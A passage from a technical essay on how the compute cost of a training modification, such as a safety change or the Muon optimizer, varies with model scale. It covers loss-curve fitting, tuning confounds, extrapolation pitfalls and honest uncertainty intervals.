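Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale of the original experiment and warned that it might change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where a new method using compute C/f(C) matches the old method using compute C. For a modification that slows training, f(C) is below 1, and predicting the slowdown in a full-size run requires knowing whether f(C) moves towards 1 or away from it as C grows.

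Some people use "compute multiplier" more loosely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defines a multiplier of 2 as getting the same test score for $5 million instead of $10 million. His definition includes gains from running a model more efficiently on its hardware, which a FLOP count doesn't measure.

### Measuring the distance between two loss curves

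To see how the multiplier changes, the experimenter trains both models at three or more sizes, tunes each model at each size, and plots final loss against compute. A curve of the form

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

usually fits each set of points well. At any loss that both curves cover, the horizontal distance between them gives the multiplier. If the two models have the same loss floor E, and primes mark the modified model, then

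slowdown factor = (A′ / A)^(1/α′) × C^(α/α′ − 1)

where C is the baseline's compute. With equal exponents, the last term is 1 and the price is constant. If the modified model's exponent is smaller, the price rises with scale.

The experimenter can also fit only the baseline's curve, as Wen and colleagues do for AdamW. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) connects the baseline's points with straight lines on logarithmic axes. This interpolation suits a modification that slows training, because most of the modified model's losses then fall between two baseline points. The loss at the smallest size is the exception, so the experimenter should train one extra, even smaller baseline.

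Small differences in loss mean large differences in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that, with an exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. They estimate that final losses vary by about 0.1% between runs with identical settings, which at the same exponent is equivalent to about 2% of the compute. If the extra compute a modification needs appears to fall from 9% to 7% between two model sizes, it might therefore not have changed at all.

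### How past improvements changed with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains from the main improvements to language models between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The LSTM's scaling exponent was 0.067, compared with 0.093 for the transformer.

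They also built a "retro" transformer with an older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, close enough to 0.093 that they think the effect of the newer parts doesn't depend on scale. In their reconstruction, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

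That is a reasonable conclusion about gains of a hundredfold or more, but it is less reassuring for someone estimating how much a safety modification will slow training. By the formula above, the difference between exponents of 0.093 and 0.089 would multiply the slowdown factor by about 1.9 over a millionfold increase in compute, so a 10% slowdown in a small test would become about 105%. That difference could decide whether a developer adopts an interpretable design, even though it hardly matters to the history of the field.

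Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains don't simply multiply. The individual savings in their small-scale tests multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the combined improvements saved only a factor of 7.9. A full-size recipe contains many parts that a small baseline lacks, so the extra training time a modification requires could change even if size itself had no effect.

The speedrun offers a more direct test of whole recipes. At 124 million parameters, the code of 18 October 2024 was roughly 3.5 times as fast as Karpathy's baseline. At 1.5 billion, matching the largest GPT-2 was still 2.5 times cheaper, according to *Modded-NanoGPT*. The loss curves at the two sizes also show similar gains, slightly larger for the small model. Most of the benefit therefore remained after a twelvefold increase in size. The comparison doesn't show which parts of the recipe were responsible, and some may have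 helped only the small model.

### Muon at larger sizes

Muon is the best-known method to come from the speedrun. Developers have used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports its use in GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. This is good evidence that a method from a 124-million-parameter contest can work in models thousands of times larger, but it doesn't show how much compute Muon saves at that scale.

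Muon's rescaling of each update is only approximate, and the weakest directions in an update get weaker as models grow, so the approximation needed checking at larger sizes. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* finds that even in much larger models, the speedrun's approximation stays accurate enough for layers up to the middle or somewhat beyond. DeepSeek-V4 uses a more accurate approximation.

Direct comparisons with AdamW at large sizes are rarer and harder to interpret. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on a model with 72 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Muon did better, but with twice the batch size, so the result can't be attributed to the optimizer alone. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tests both on an image-generation model at four sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. At every size, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the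 same number of steps but took more time to reach the same intermediate losses.

An advantage in pretraining loss may also disappear after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models.

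### When poor tuning looks like a trend

Researchers disagree about whether Muon's saving shrinks with model size. Wen and colleagues measured speedups that shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. They predict from fitted curves that at 7 billion parameters, with 20 tokens per parameter, Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW.

Qiu and colleagues found that Muon's speedup stayed at about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, then adjusted its settings for the larger ones by fixed rules. Muon's learning rate depended on the shape of each matrix, and its weight decay fell in proportion to the network's width. When they kept the settings constant instead, the speedup quickly vanished as the models grew. Reducing both settings in proportion to width works well for AdamW, but it left Muon with a speedup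 below 1.1 at the largest size.

Tuning may not explain the whole disagreement, because the two studies also differ in batch size and other details. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller models, and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the predicted settings suited Muon less well, its speedup would have seemed to shrink. Qiu and colleagues checked the settings of all their optimizers on larger models by halving and doubling them, which makes their flat trend somewhat more convincing up to 1.4 billion parameters. But they also noticed that the best learning rate drifted slowly, so their tuning rules may fail at larger sizes.

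Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, shows that tuning can reverse a trend. She tested a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls, on models that used between 1.9 and 15 million parameters per token. When both versions used the same settings, the variant appeared to cut the smallest model's compute by a factor of 1.52. After she tuned both, the factor was 1.03. As the models grew, the variant's advantage with shared settings shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte, while its advantage after tuning grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. The growth after tuning is tentative because she ran the two larger sizes with only one seed.

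Xin also tried to predict the best settings for her largest model from the two smaller ones. Her predictions were too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Using them would have raised the loss by 0.0014 to 0.0020 bits per byte, a large share of the 0.0051 she was trying to measure. An experimenter who can't run a full search at the largest size should at least try values on either side of the predicted ones, for both models.

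### Extrapolating from three prices

Suppose an experimenter has done all this and measured prices of 12%, 9% and 7% at 100 million, 320 million and 1 billion parameters. The numbers are invented. The price is clearly falling, and it is tempting to continue the trend to 100 billion. One way is to assume that the slowdown factor is a power of model size, as it would be if the two loss curves had the same floor and different exponents:

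slowdown factor = 1.118 × (N / 10^8)^(−0.0198)

Another is to assume that part of the price fades as the model grows and 5 percentage points remain:

price = 5% + 7.16% × (N / 10^8)^(−0.544)

| Parameters | Measured price | Power of model size | Lasting price of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 12% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| 320 million | 9% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| 10 billion | None | 2.1% | 5.6% |
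| 100 billion | None | −2.5% | 5.2% |

Both curves come within 0.3 percentage points of every measurement, well within the usual noise. But for a $100 million training run, one predicts a saving of $2.5 million and the other an extra cost of $5.2 million.

A trend can also reverse. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers in 2020 to use most of any additional compute for larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the newer advice saves. The saving is a factor of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOPs, almost nothing at 10^19, and 3.4 at 10^22. Someone who tested only from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs would have concluded that the benefit was disappearing.

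### What an honest interval looks like

A statistical interval can be narrow within the range of the experiments. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a loss of 2.635, with an interval from 1.49 to 1.63. The study calculated this interval by resampling the points on each loss curve and refitting the curve 500 times. The interval accounts for the scatter of the points around a curve of one assumed shape, here with a loss floor of zero, but not for the possibility that the shape is wrong, which matters much more outside the measured range.

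Gundlach and colleagues show how large that uncertainty can be. They estimate a total gain of 3,360 at 2023 compute levels, which are far beyond those in their own experiments. Changing the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, gives estimates from 485 to 35,860.

In the invented example, suppose each measured price has a standard error of one percentage point. The power-law fit then gives a 95% interval of about −9% to 4% at 100 billion parameters. If the price instead levels off at an unknown value, the data are compatible with a lasting price of up to about 9%. An honest report would therefore give a price of 7% at 1 billion parameters, with an interval of 5% to 9%, and a range of −9% to 9% at 100 billion, with the caveat that even this range assumes the price doesn't start rising again.

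Another pair of runs would help more than a better statistical method. At 10 billion parameters, the two fits predict that the modification adds 2.1% and 5.6% to training time, and a measurement with the same standard error could distinguish these. At 20 tokens per parameter, each run would need a hundredth of the full-size run's compute, so the pair would add about 2% to the compute required, not counting tuning or repeats. A developer seriously considering the modification could afford that, though few academic groups could.
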